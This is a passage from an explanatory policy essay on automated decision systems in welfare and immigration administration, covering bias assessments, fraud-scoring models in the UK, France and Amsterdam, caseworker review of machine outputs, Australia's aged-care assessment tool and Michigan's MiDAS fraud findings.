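The department agreed to publish its analysis of bias after criticism from a parliamentary committee, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) calls its statistics experimental. The department considers them alongside the scale of fraud, the safeguards and any delay to payments to decide whether the model is a reasonable and proportionate way to prevent fraud. A court would ask a similar question about a discriminatory effect, but here the department is assessing its own model.

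Outsiders have reached different views. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes the disparities as consistent and criticises the department for going to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The IMA, which protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

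Whether the model is proportionate also depends on its benefits. Over three years, caseworkers rejected about 7,000 requests that it had flagged. The campaigners say it scores almost a million requests a year. If that was true in all three years, caseworkers rejected roughly one in 400 of the scored requests after the model flagged them.

### France's family benefits score

The French family benefits agency, Cnaf, covers 13.8 million households and has scored them for years. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the agency admitted it had never audited its earlier model for bias. In October 2024, fifteen organisations took the agency to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to have the score banned. Ten more have since joined the case, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by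 La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading it.

The claimants argue that the score exposes poor people to more checks, since low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum income benefit all raise it. La Quadrature du Net also argues that targeting single-parent families is sex discrimination, because women head most of these families. The French ombudsman has told the court that the algorithm discriminates. The claimants also cite a 2025 internal study in which, they say, the agency recognised discriminatory effects.

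The agency replaced the model in January 2026. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the new one is designed to identify households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. Developers left out nationality, gender, address, and records of earlier checks and online account use. They kept income because they considered it unavoidable to take a claimant's economic situation into account. The model uses logistic regression, which gives each factor a readable weight, and the agency has published the code and the weights. An official still decides whether to carry out a check.

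That publication weakens the Dutch government's argument for keeping SyRI secret. People can't easily change many of the French factors, such as having a child over 19 or a court-appointed guardian, to avoid a check. An agency could withhold the few factors that people can easily manipulate and publish the rest.

The agency can defend its choice of target on practical grounds. In May 2023, auditors refused to certify the family benefits accounts for 2022. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, reports that errors in claimants' declarations still had a gross effect of €5.1 billion 24 months after payment. In 2024, officials carried out 2.5 million checks on documents or in person, and the model selected about 160,000 (6.5%) of these cases.

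Members of the agency's ethics committee asked why the model targets only overpayments when mistakes go both ways. Cnaf (2025) answered that claimants or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. This difference explains the choice financially, but it does not help a family in the remaining 10%, which is short of money and whose file the model does not rank higher for being underpaid.

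Income raises a harder legal problem than nationality. A benefit that depends on changing earnings gives people more chances to make mistakes, so a model that predicts mistakes accurately will tend to select poorer households. The agency can argue that it is checking where the errors are. Claimants can reply that most people in those households have made no significant error and still have to go through the checks. A court will have to decide how much extra scrutiny of a disadvantaged group the recovered money justifies.

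As of late 2026, the Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled, although the claimants had expected a hearing in the spring. The change of model complicates the case because the claimants are challenging a refusal from September 2024, when the old version was in use. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court in February that the agency had not yet answered a request for that version's code.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

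Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start with Smart Check, a model for deciding which applications for social assistance needed a closer look. Reporting supported by the Pulitzer Center describes the project as an effort to work openly and protect vulnerable applicants, rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. According to the City of Amsterdam, developers trained the model on historical data and used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it selected. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each factor adds to a score.

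The city also consulted the Participation Council, which represents people on benefits. Its members identified variables that could lead to discrimination. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the developers made changes before the 2023 pilot.

Leaving out sensitive facts did not make the model fair. The technology speaker Mark recounts in *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that the first version unfairly targeted migrants and men. In response, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose investigators found problems in 60 of 100 migrants' files and 40 of 100 other files. In a common version of this method, each migrant's file with a problem gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each one without gets 50/40, or 1.25. The weights are reversed for the other group. Problems are then equally common in both weighted groups,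 so the model can no longer gain accuracy simply by telling the groups apart.

Reweighting reduced the original bias in tests. However, *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often when the city tried it on real applications. Reweighting had balanced a set of old cases, and the new applicants were different people. A short pilot also includes few people from any one group, so part of the reversal may have been chance.

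The city also had to decide what counted as fair. Suppose 4% of applications in one group and 1% in another contain a serious problem, and a model catches 70% of the problems and wrongly flags 10% of the sound applications in both. An honest applicant faces the same 10% risk of being flagged in either group. But about 23% of the flags in the first group are right, compared with under 7% in the second, so investigators look into far more people in the second group for each problem they find. Unless the model stopped flagging sound applications altogether, the city could equalise those percentages only by letting the risk to honest applicants differ between the groups, or by catching a much smaller share of the problems in the first group than in the second, such as 17% against 70%.

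The Pulitzer Center reports that the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, thought the early results had vindicated the work, and the city's research platform describes the pilot as positive on the measures chosen for it. The city stopped the project anyway, because the bias had come back in another form and the city council shared many of the Participation Council's concerns. Some opponents would not have accepted even a balanced model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, told Braun and colleagues he was shocked that the city planned to score every application.

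Abandoning the model did not make selection fair, because caseworkers went back to choosing files themselves, and the developers had found the bias in data from caseworkers' earlier choices. The city can still compare how often caseworkers wrongly suspect people in different groups, which would show whether dropping the model helped those people.

### Models that may only speed approvals

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses scoring to speed up decisions rather than to choose whom to investigate. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, its tools pick out straightforward, low-risk applications for a faster decision by an officer, and never refuse an application or recommend refusal. Analysts use machine learning on past decisions to help design the rules for sorting new applications. In some programmes, the system also confirms that the applicant is eligible before an officer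 makes the final decision. The department has assessed more than 7 million applications in this way.

This design has a legal advantage because an officer has to consider every application that ends in refusal and can give reasons for it, and applicants have no need to contest a machine's approval of their own visa. But the remaining applicants still have to wait in the slower queue, and past decisions affect who they are. If officers used to approve one nationality more readily, its applications will look more straightforward.

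In an invented example, two groups each have 4,000 eligible people among 5,000 applicants. The model sends 3,000 eligible people from group A and 1,500 from group B to the fast queue, where officers approve all of them. In the slow queue, officers wrongly refuse 10% of eligible applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, fast queue | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Eligible, slow queue | 1,000 | 2,500 |
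| Wrongly refused | 100 | 250 |
| Wrongly refused if officers examined everyone at a 10% error rate | 400 | 400 |

The model does not make the refusals, but eligible people in group B are two and a half times as likely to be refused as those in group A. If a fast decision takes two weeks and a slow one takes ten, group A waits 5.2 weeks on average and group B waits 7.6.

The best argument for the design is that both groups do better than they would without the model, but this assumes that the error rate in the slow queue stays at 10%. The rate may be higher because the easy applications are no longer in that queue, and the mistakes may always have been concentrated among the hard ones. If all 400 of group B's wrongful refusals came from the 2,500 people now in the slow queue, the error rate there is 16% and the model has prevented none of those refusals. The rate could rise further if officers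 treat a file's presence in the slow queue as a warning.

Waiting times depend on what the department does with the time it saves. If officers move to the slow queue, everyone may get an answer sooner. If the department cuts their posts, people in the slow queue may wait as long as before or longer. A late approval is of little use to a student whose course has started or a visitor who wanted to attend a funeral. Neither can challenge a refusal, because the department never refused them. Canadian applicants can ask the Federal Court to order a decision after an unreasonable delay, but by then the date has often passed.

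The department could measure the effect by sending a random sample of low-risk applications to the slow queue without telling the officers there. If the officers refuse many of them, either the fast queue is too lenient or the slow one is too strict, and rereading the refused files would help show which.

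## Caseworkers' discretion and their review of machine outputs

An official who makes the final decision is a safeguard against errors by a sorting model or a drafting tool only if they notice when the machine is wrong and act on it. Whether they do depends on what they know, how much time they have and what happens to them when they disagree with it. Agencies usually answer objections to these tools by pointing to that official. Data protection law in the EU and Britain partly supports this answer, because its strictest rules cover only decisions made without real human involvement.

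### Discretion in practice

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described how teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy from the bottom of their organisations. Because they always have more clients than they have time for, they make people wait, sort them into rough categories and concentrate on those most likely to succeed. Lipsky argued that these routines, repeated over thousands of cases, are in effect the policy the public receives, regardless of the statute's terms.

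Much of this latitude is not discretion in the legal sense. A PIP caseworker cannot change the number of points needed for an award, but decides whether to phone a claimant about a vague answer or treat it as weak evidence. An online form that rejects vague answers removes that choice, while a program that only adds up the points does not affect it.

In 2002, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed caseworkers' discretion in two agencies, one for student grants and one for traffic fines. At first, officials decided cases themselves. Later, they followed fixed steps on a screen. Eventually the computer decided almost every case, and the remaining staff built the system, maintained it or answered questions from the public. Bovens and Zouridis called this last stage a "system-level" bureaucracy. Discretion had moved to the lawyers and programmers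 who turned the legislation into code, and citizens never meet them.

System designers can take away discretion that Parliament has granted. In 2022, a change in Australian law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a jobseeker's payment. Nobody added a step for officials to make this decision to the largely automated system, which stopped payments incorrectly for more than two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes the problem in its subtitle as "when the law is changed but the system isn't".

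*"We Would Never Write That Down"* (2021), by Anette Petersen and colleagues, is a field study of how caseworkers in a Danish job centre use their remaining discretion. Staff had to place unemployed people in formal categories. They relied partly on informal judgements about a person's character and situation, which they negotiated with colleagues and revised as they learned more. They could have recorded these judgements but thought it wrong to fix them in a permanent file. A model trained on the centre's records would therefore learn which category each person was placed in, but little of why the caseworker chose it.

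The job centre's staff protected clients from a damaging label, but they also kept part of the real grounds for decisions out of the record. If an unwritten view of a client's character helps to decide their case, the client cannot see it or dispute it, so this example does not simply support leaving caseworkers alone.

### What caseworkers know, and how they go wrong

Caseworkers often know why a fact is true when the database contains only the fact. A missed appointment may mean that someone has lost interest in finding work or that their child was in hospital. Caseworkers may also have newer information than the database contains, or have seen the person's home. They can ask another question, whereas a scoring model has to use the data it receives.

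The case against discretion rests on evidence that officials treat people unequally. Corrado Giulietti, Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 local public services in the United States. The offices answered 72% of the emails signed with white-sounding names and 68% of those signed with Black-sounding names. Answering an email involves hardly any legal discretion, so the gap reflects uneven effort, which appeal tribunals don't see. In Denmark, Mogens Jin Pedersen and colleagues (2018) found that employment caseworkers were more likely to sanction clients from ethnic minorities, both in administrative data and in an experiment with invented cases. Officials can also favour applicants through extra effort, for example by searching harder for a missing document because the applicant is likeable or has a councillor's support. Differences between asylum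 judges in the same building show how large the combined effect can be.

Some of this bias may come from overwork. Simon Calmar Andersen and Thorbjørn Sejr Guul found in a field experiment that Danish teachers discriminated less against minority pupils when given more resources. This fits Lipsky's account, in which people use stereotypes because they have no time to look properly. The finding also suggests that an agency that introduces a model to cut staff may make the remaining human judgement worse.

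Since both the system and the caseworker make mistakes, adding a reviewer can raise or lower the total. Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong outputs, and spoils a share w of the right ones by overriding them. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

ec > (1 − e)w

If a system gets 10% of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects half the mistakes but spoils 5% of the correct outputs, review fixes 50 cases and damages 45. If the system improves and gets only 5% of cases wrong, the same reviewer fixes 25 and damages about 48. Reviewers therefore have to be more selective about which outputs they change as the system improves. This calculation counts every mistake equally, which an agency should not do if a wrongful refusal leaves someone without food and a wrongful award costs a few pounds.

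### The Allegheny hotline

The most informative evidence from daily practice comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since 2016, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. The staff member decides with a supervisor whether to open an investigation. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and only a supervisor can waive it.

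For some time, the software miscalculated certain inputs and showed staff scores that were too high or too low, which made it possible to test whether they noticed bad scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) compares staff decisions with what the correct scores would have been. Staff changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

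They could do this because they had the caller's account and could look up family records themselves. The finding may not apply to officials who see only the score, or to faults that also affect everything else on their screen.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of decisions at the same hotline and interviewed the staff. They compared the staff's decisions with those that would have resulted from following the score alone. Following the score alone, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children, compared with a gap of 9 points in the staff's decisions. Staff disagreed with the score in about a third of cases. They told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what the tool left out.

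The county called the comparison hypothetical, which is fair because it had never planned to base decisions on the score alone. A smaller gap also does not show that staff picked the right families. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a child under the opposite decision, so the effect on accuracy is much less certain than the effect on the gap.

In interviews by Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022), staff described organisational pressure over how they used the score, and felt that the tool predicted something different from what they were trying to decide. A call screener wants to know whether a child is safe tonight, while the score estimates the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. Staff therefore sometimes disagreed with the score because they were assessing a different risk.

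Caseworkers may also benefit from a score without obeying it. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial of a child protection scoring tool in a Colorado county. Children whose cases came before teams with access to the score later had fewer hospital visits for injuries, although the teams did not simply follow the score. The researchers' analysis of discussion notes suggests that the tool helped the teams concentrate on details of the allegation. These findings are a better argument for giving caseworkers a score than any comparison of human and machine performance.

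### Deference in experiments and in job centres

Researchers have long worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer more than a person giving the same advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for it in three Dutch experiments. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Some saw a prediction from an algorithm, and others saw the same prediction from a human expert.

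| Participants | Trusted the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it matched an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The second result is selective deference, meaning that people more readily accepted a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, regardless of who or what had made it. A reviewer with this bias would uphold a biased model's negative predictions about minorities and override mainly those about people from the majority. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made them more alert to discrimination. It is unknown whether that alertness lasts.

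The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 that professionals making hiring or lending decisions followed the recommendations of a discriminatory AI system as readily as those of a fair one. The study involved about 1,400 people in Germany and Italy who worked in human resources and banking. Each saw only a few cases, so they had little chance to spot a pattern that would be invisible in any single file.

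From 2014, a program in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles using data and their answers to an interview. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. Clerks could change the result, but the ministry's figures showed that they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

That rate alone doesn't prove that clerks were careless, because a very accurate program would also produce few overrides. But if the program was wrong about 10% of people, and every override was correct, the clerks caught fewer than 6% of its mistakes. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that obtained the figures, attributed the rate to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Some clerks also seem to have steered the interview answers towards the profile they wanted, which would not count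 as an override. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government ended it the following year.

Evidence on language models is newer and much more limited. Jennah Gosciak and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people with food assistance and similar programmes. Caseworkers working alone answered 49% of a set of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers gave others chatbot suggestions whose accuracy they had set in advance. When 96% to 100% of the suggestions were correct, caseworkers' accuracy was 27 percentage points higher, at about 76%, though they would have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion. Incorrect suggestions cut accuracy by two thirds on easy questions that most caseworkers could answer unaided.

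So these caseworkers both rejected good advice and accepted bad advice, and human review of such a chatbot would have been of little use if they could not tell the two apart. However, they were answering test questions with no client to talk to, so they lacked the advantage that the Allegheny staff had.

### Green's objection to required oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, such as judging how good a prediction is and correcting it when it is wrong. He also argues that requiring oversight makes matters worse, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt systems they would otherwise have trouble defending. A vendor can say that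 the tool only advises, the agency can say that an official decides, and both can blame the official when something goes wrong.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public and elected bodies approve the system. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the official. Most agencies could not currently meet the evidence requirement, since few have measured how often their caseworkers catch a wrong output.

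The evidence is arguably more mixed than Green's first claim allows, since the Allegheny staff caught bad scores during their actual work. Green could answer that nobody knew they did this until researchers happened to study a fault, which supports his demand for testing in advance.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a different reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), pointing out that people in automated systems do many jobs besides correcting errors. A person may keep the service running when the software fails, give the claimant someone to talk to, slow down a harmful process or take responsibility. A caseworker who rarely improves accuracy may still be worth having for these reasons, but the agency has to decide which job it wants done and equip the person for it. The argument is persuasive for hospitals and aircraft as well as benefits. It is little help to an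 agency that has justified its system to a court or parliament by saying that officials will correct its mistakes.

Green's worry about legitimacy is most convincing where the human cannot change the result, as in the system Australia has built for aged care.

### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

The Support at Home programme pays for help that lets older Australians stay in their own homes. Since 1 November 2025, an assessor has visited or phoned each applicant and entered details of their health, mobility and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a level of funding and another sets the applicant's place in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based.

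In its early guidance, the department promised assessors that they could override the tool's results. According to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, the department removed this option before the tool went live, without consulting care providers or consumer advocates. Assessors have had to leave a result unchanged even when they think it is clinically wrong.

The legal basis for the ban on overrides is a little obscure. In a speech in March 2026, a senator on the committee that examines such rules said he had found the ban on page 37 of a user guide, and that the rule the guide cited did not mention overrides (Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*). The Ombudsman later took the view that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. Both can be right, because a rule that does not mention overrides does not give assessors the power to make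 them. The rule against fettering discretion is also little help to an applicant here, since these rules appear to leave the assessor no discretion.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent official who monitors the system, described how the funding algorithm works in a submission to a Senate inquiry, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026). The algorithm first gives heavy weight to physical independence. Someone with dementia who can physically shower, but not safely alone, may therefore count as independent and move towards a low level of funding before the algorithm factors in their memory or judgement. The algorithm converts the assessment answers directly into a funding level, without first working out which services the person needs and their cost.

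Priority for a place depends on a separate points total.

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Urgent need for home support services | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Has waited over six months in a small rural town or remote area | 1 |

Five points make a case urgent, four make it high priority, and two or three make it medium. A city resident with dementia who lives alone gets two points and an estimated wait of six to seven months. If the assessor also records an urgent need for home support, the total rises to four, so the case is high priority but still not urgent. At the end of 2025, the system classed 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue as urgent, about one in a thousand.

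### Complaints and review requests

Applicants made 989 requests for review after the tool became mandatory, Liao reports, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June 2026, the department had finalised 606. The outcomes Liao lists account for 541 of them:

- The department affirmed 92 decisions.
- It changed or set aside 132.
- Applicants withdrew 215 requests.
- The department found that 102 had no legal standing.

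The department therefore changed the result in 59% of the cases where it reached the merits. People with the strongest grounds are the most likely to complain, so this figure is not the tool's error rate. The number of requests is also small compared with the half a million assessments the minister expects this year. But many applicants are frail or have dementia, so the low number is poor evidence that the rest are satisfied. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

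One reason to expect mistakes, according to an expert commentary in Aged Care Insite, is that the tool combines 11 tests that were validated separately and each have some rate of error. If each test had an independent 5% chance of error, at least one would be wrong for 43% of people (1 − 0.95¹¹). Many such errors would not change the funding level, but nobody has studied how well the combined result predicts the services people turn out to need.

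Phone assessments add to the problem. The Inspector-General reports that many assessors think older people understate how much help they need, and an assessor on the phone cannot see an unsafe bathroom. When wrong results came to light, the department suggested that assessors had entered poor information. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* objects that the department was blaming people it had forbidden to correct the mistakes. Poor inputs may well explain some cases, but assessors are still being held responsible for outcomes they cannot control, which is an extreme form of the arrangement Green warned about.

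### The Senate and the Ombudsman

The government first made an exception for motor neurone disease. In June 2026, after the tool had repeatedly missed how fast people with the disease were declining, the government changed the rules so that the diagnosis alone earns the five points for urgent priority.

Seeking a general remedy, the opposition introduced a bill with the Greens and an independent senator that would let qualified assessors depart from the algorithm when they believe it has underestimated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the result was wrong could demand a reassessment. The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, according to the Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). It cannot become law without the House of Representatives,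 where the government has a majority. The Senate's wider inquiry was due to report on 24 November, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program* page.

In April, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The country's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed it and called for human oversight (Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026)). The main finding of the Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, was that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026)). The department had not adequately explained how answers lead to results, and it had not complied with two recommendations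 of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One covered plain explanations, review and published algorithms, and the other covered a body to audit automated decisions.

The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks earlier. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether the information would let outside experts reproduce an assessment. If they cannot, the tool might remain a "technological black box", even though it only applies written rules.

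The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Liao reports that officials had also told a Senate hearing that nobody trialled the algorithm itself before launch. Testing whether people can answer the questions is useful, but it cannot show whether the final rules give them the right funding.

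The Ombudsman did not test how clinically accurate the results were, so the finding of unreasonable administration concerns the safeguards. The tool could still be more accurate on average than the assessors it constrains. The Ombudsman's main recommendation was legislation to let officials with delegated power substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests.

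### The government's argument for consistency

The government accepted six of the ten recommendations, but not this one. Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, conceded that the system "is not always getting it right" but argued that it was still fairer, faster and more accurate than the one it replaced (The Weekly Times, *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes*, 2026).

The fairness argument deserves more respect than the Senate gave it. Funding is limited, so a higher award for one person means less money or a longer wait for somebody else, whom the assessor does not see when sympathising with the applicant. Outside organisations carry out the assessments under contracts worth A$1.5 billion over five years, and their staff could develop very different habits. Under the Senate's bill, overrides would correct only underestimates, so every override would add to the cost.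 A uniform rule also protects people who are bad at asking for help from losing out to those with persuasive families.

The claim about speed is weaker because Rae compared the median wait for assessment, under a month, with the longest waits under the old system, "as long as 10 months". According to the Inspector-General's figures, the median wait for assessment was 27 days in 2024–25 and 25 days in early 2026, and the median time from application to the start of ongoing services was 347 days.

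Consistency also requires rules that account for relevant differences, such as whether someone who can lift a kettle forgets that it is boiling. A ban on overrides does not remove human judgement, because assessors still choose how to record an answer. An assessor who knows how the algorithm treats "needs some help" can write something stronger. The Polish clerks appear to have done this. The assessor's judgement then looks like a fact about the applicant in the data, so managers cannot count how often it is used.

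Rae said there had "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment. But that person gathers the facts and has no say in the result. In the terms of the Allegheny studies, the assessor has the information needed to spot a bad result but lacks the authority to do anything about it.

Parliament has legislated an escalation route, available from 11 January 2027, for people with complex conditions that the tool cannot properly assess. An assessor can advise that the tool is unsuitable, and if a department official accepts the advice, the department can use what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach". This goes further than re-entering the answers, but the assessor has to persuade someone who has not met the applicant. The route is also for exceptional circumstances, so it may not help a person with an ordinary condition and a plainly wrong result. When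 the government first announced the plan in July, the Inspector-General thought it fell well short of a human override.

An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027. It could settle the factual dispute by having two clinicians assess each person in a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's results. Using two clinicians would show how much they disagree with each other. If they agree with each other much more than with the tool, the government will struggle to justify a near-total ban.

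### What real review requires

The first constraint on review is staff time, which agencies can estimate in advance. If Australian assessors challenged 2% of half a million results and each challenge took two hours, the work would occupy about 12 full-time staff. Even at a 10% rate, it would occupy only about 60. The main expense of overrides in aged care is the extra funding, and a government that objects to that expense should say so openly. In a system like Nevada's, by contrast, the review itself may cost as much as the automation saves.

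A reviewer also needs information that the system did not use, or at least the evidence behind its output. The Allegheny staff, for example, had the information from the call. An official who sees only a score has to guess whether to believe it. The order in which reviewers see information also matters. In an experiment published in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the machine's. Participants liked these versions least, so an agency that judges a tool by staff satisfaction may choose a less safe design.

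The person who has the information needs the authority to change the result. If only a supervisor or a distant delegate can change it, the agency should record how often caseworkers ask for a change and how often they get one. If nearly every request is refused, caseworkers will soon make very few.

Caseworkers must also be able to disagree with the machine without putting themselves at a disadvantage. Formal punishment is rare, but extra work for each disagreement, as in Nevada's plan, discourages them, and so does a performance target that counts finished files. An agency should judge an override by the evidence available at the time, because some good decisions turn out badly, and a caseworker who followed the machine can always cite its output as an excuse.

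Monitoring then has to distinguish a good system from an inattentive reviewer. Airport security tests whether screeners are paying attention with software that projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real bags. An agency could test caseworkers in a similar way, without putting live claims at risk, by adding closed files to their training queues. Some files would have correct outputs and others deliberately wrong ones. The agency could then measure how many errors each caseworker catches and how many correct outputs they wrongly change.

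The agency should also compare overrides across groups of claimants, because the total number of overrides would not reveal differences between groups. Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where the law made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode that default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

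When caseworkers often override the system in one kind of case, the rules are usually at fault. If assessors in every region had been raising the priority of people with motor neurone disease, a monthly count of overrides would have revealed the gap in the points system without a public campaign. The department could then have changed the rule for everyone with the diagnosis, including people whose assessors had not raised their priority.

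## Notice, access to information and appeal

Agency staff may overlook a gap in the rules for months, as they did with motor neurone disease in Australia's aged care tool. Until they find it, the people affected have to challenge their own decisions. Contestability is a person's practical ability to do this. It depends on six steps:

- learning that the agency has made a decision
- learning that a system took part in it
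- seeing the data and the logic behind the result
- correcting what is wrong
- getting a fresh decision from someone with the power to change the outcome
- keeping any payments in the meantime

Someone who isn't notified of a decision, or can't get information about it, gets no benefit from a right of appeal. Deanna Amato had a right of appeal against her Robodebt, but she did not know about the debt until the government had taken her tax refund.

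### The American due process tests

The US Constitution forbids states from taking people's property without due process of law, and courts treat a benefit that someone already receives as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York had ended welfare payments before holding full hearings. The Supreme Court reasoned that people with no other income would be too busy finding food and rent to fight the decision. Before stopping payments, the agency therefore had to give recipients timely notice of its reasons and let them present evidence in person and question witnesses against them. An impartial official then had to decide based only on evidence from the hearing.

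*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) replaced this fixed list with a balance of three factors: the claimant's interest, the risk of error and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Eldridge's hearing could wait until after his disability benefits stopped because they did not depend on financial need and the decision relied mostly on medical reports. He could also see the file and reply in writing before the payments ended.

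Judges seldom put numbers on these factors, but the test resembles a calculation in which a safeguard is worth having if:

reduction in the chance of error × harm from an error > cost of the safeguard

If a proper explanation in a benefit letter would let one recipient in 100 correct a wrongful cut of $3,000, the explanation is worth $30 per letter on average. A program can add it for much less, because the agency pays for the code once and uses it in every letter. Automation does less to reduce the cost of a hearing. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that weighing costs and benefits this way neglects dignity and equality, which matter even when a hearing would not change the result.

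### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, the program could find people guilty of fraud without any official taking part. The fullest account of how it worked is Judge Batchelder's partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2023), which draws on years of evidence from the trial court.

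MiDAS opened a case when a former employer objected to a claim, or when someone's benefits did not match their wages. It averaged wages over a whole quarter, so pay from a new job in March could count against benefits received in January. Robodebt later averaged wages in much the same way, over longer periods.

The program then sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the program ignored the answer "no". It also asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits, but the eight answers offered did not include meeting the conditions. MiDAS found fraud if they ticked "I needed the money" or did not reply within ten days. Federal investigators found that most of the automatic findings resulted from a failure to reply.

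Many people had no reason to expect a letter, because the program searched six years of records and some had stopped claiming benefits long before. It used whatever address it had on file, and thousands of letters came back as undeliverable. The agency left unanswered more than 90% of calls to the number it gave for questions. People who appealed arrived at a hearing without the agency's information, because nobody there could access MiDAS and there were no paper copies.

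The penalty was four times the benefits in question, plus repayment and interest of 1% a month. A person who had received $400 could owe $3,232 four years later. The agency collected these debts from wages and tax refunds.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the first state review covered only some of the cases and found 93% of their fraud findings wrong. Batchelder noted that others had since questioned this figure. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a larger review of 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed.

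| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

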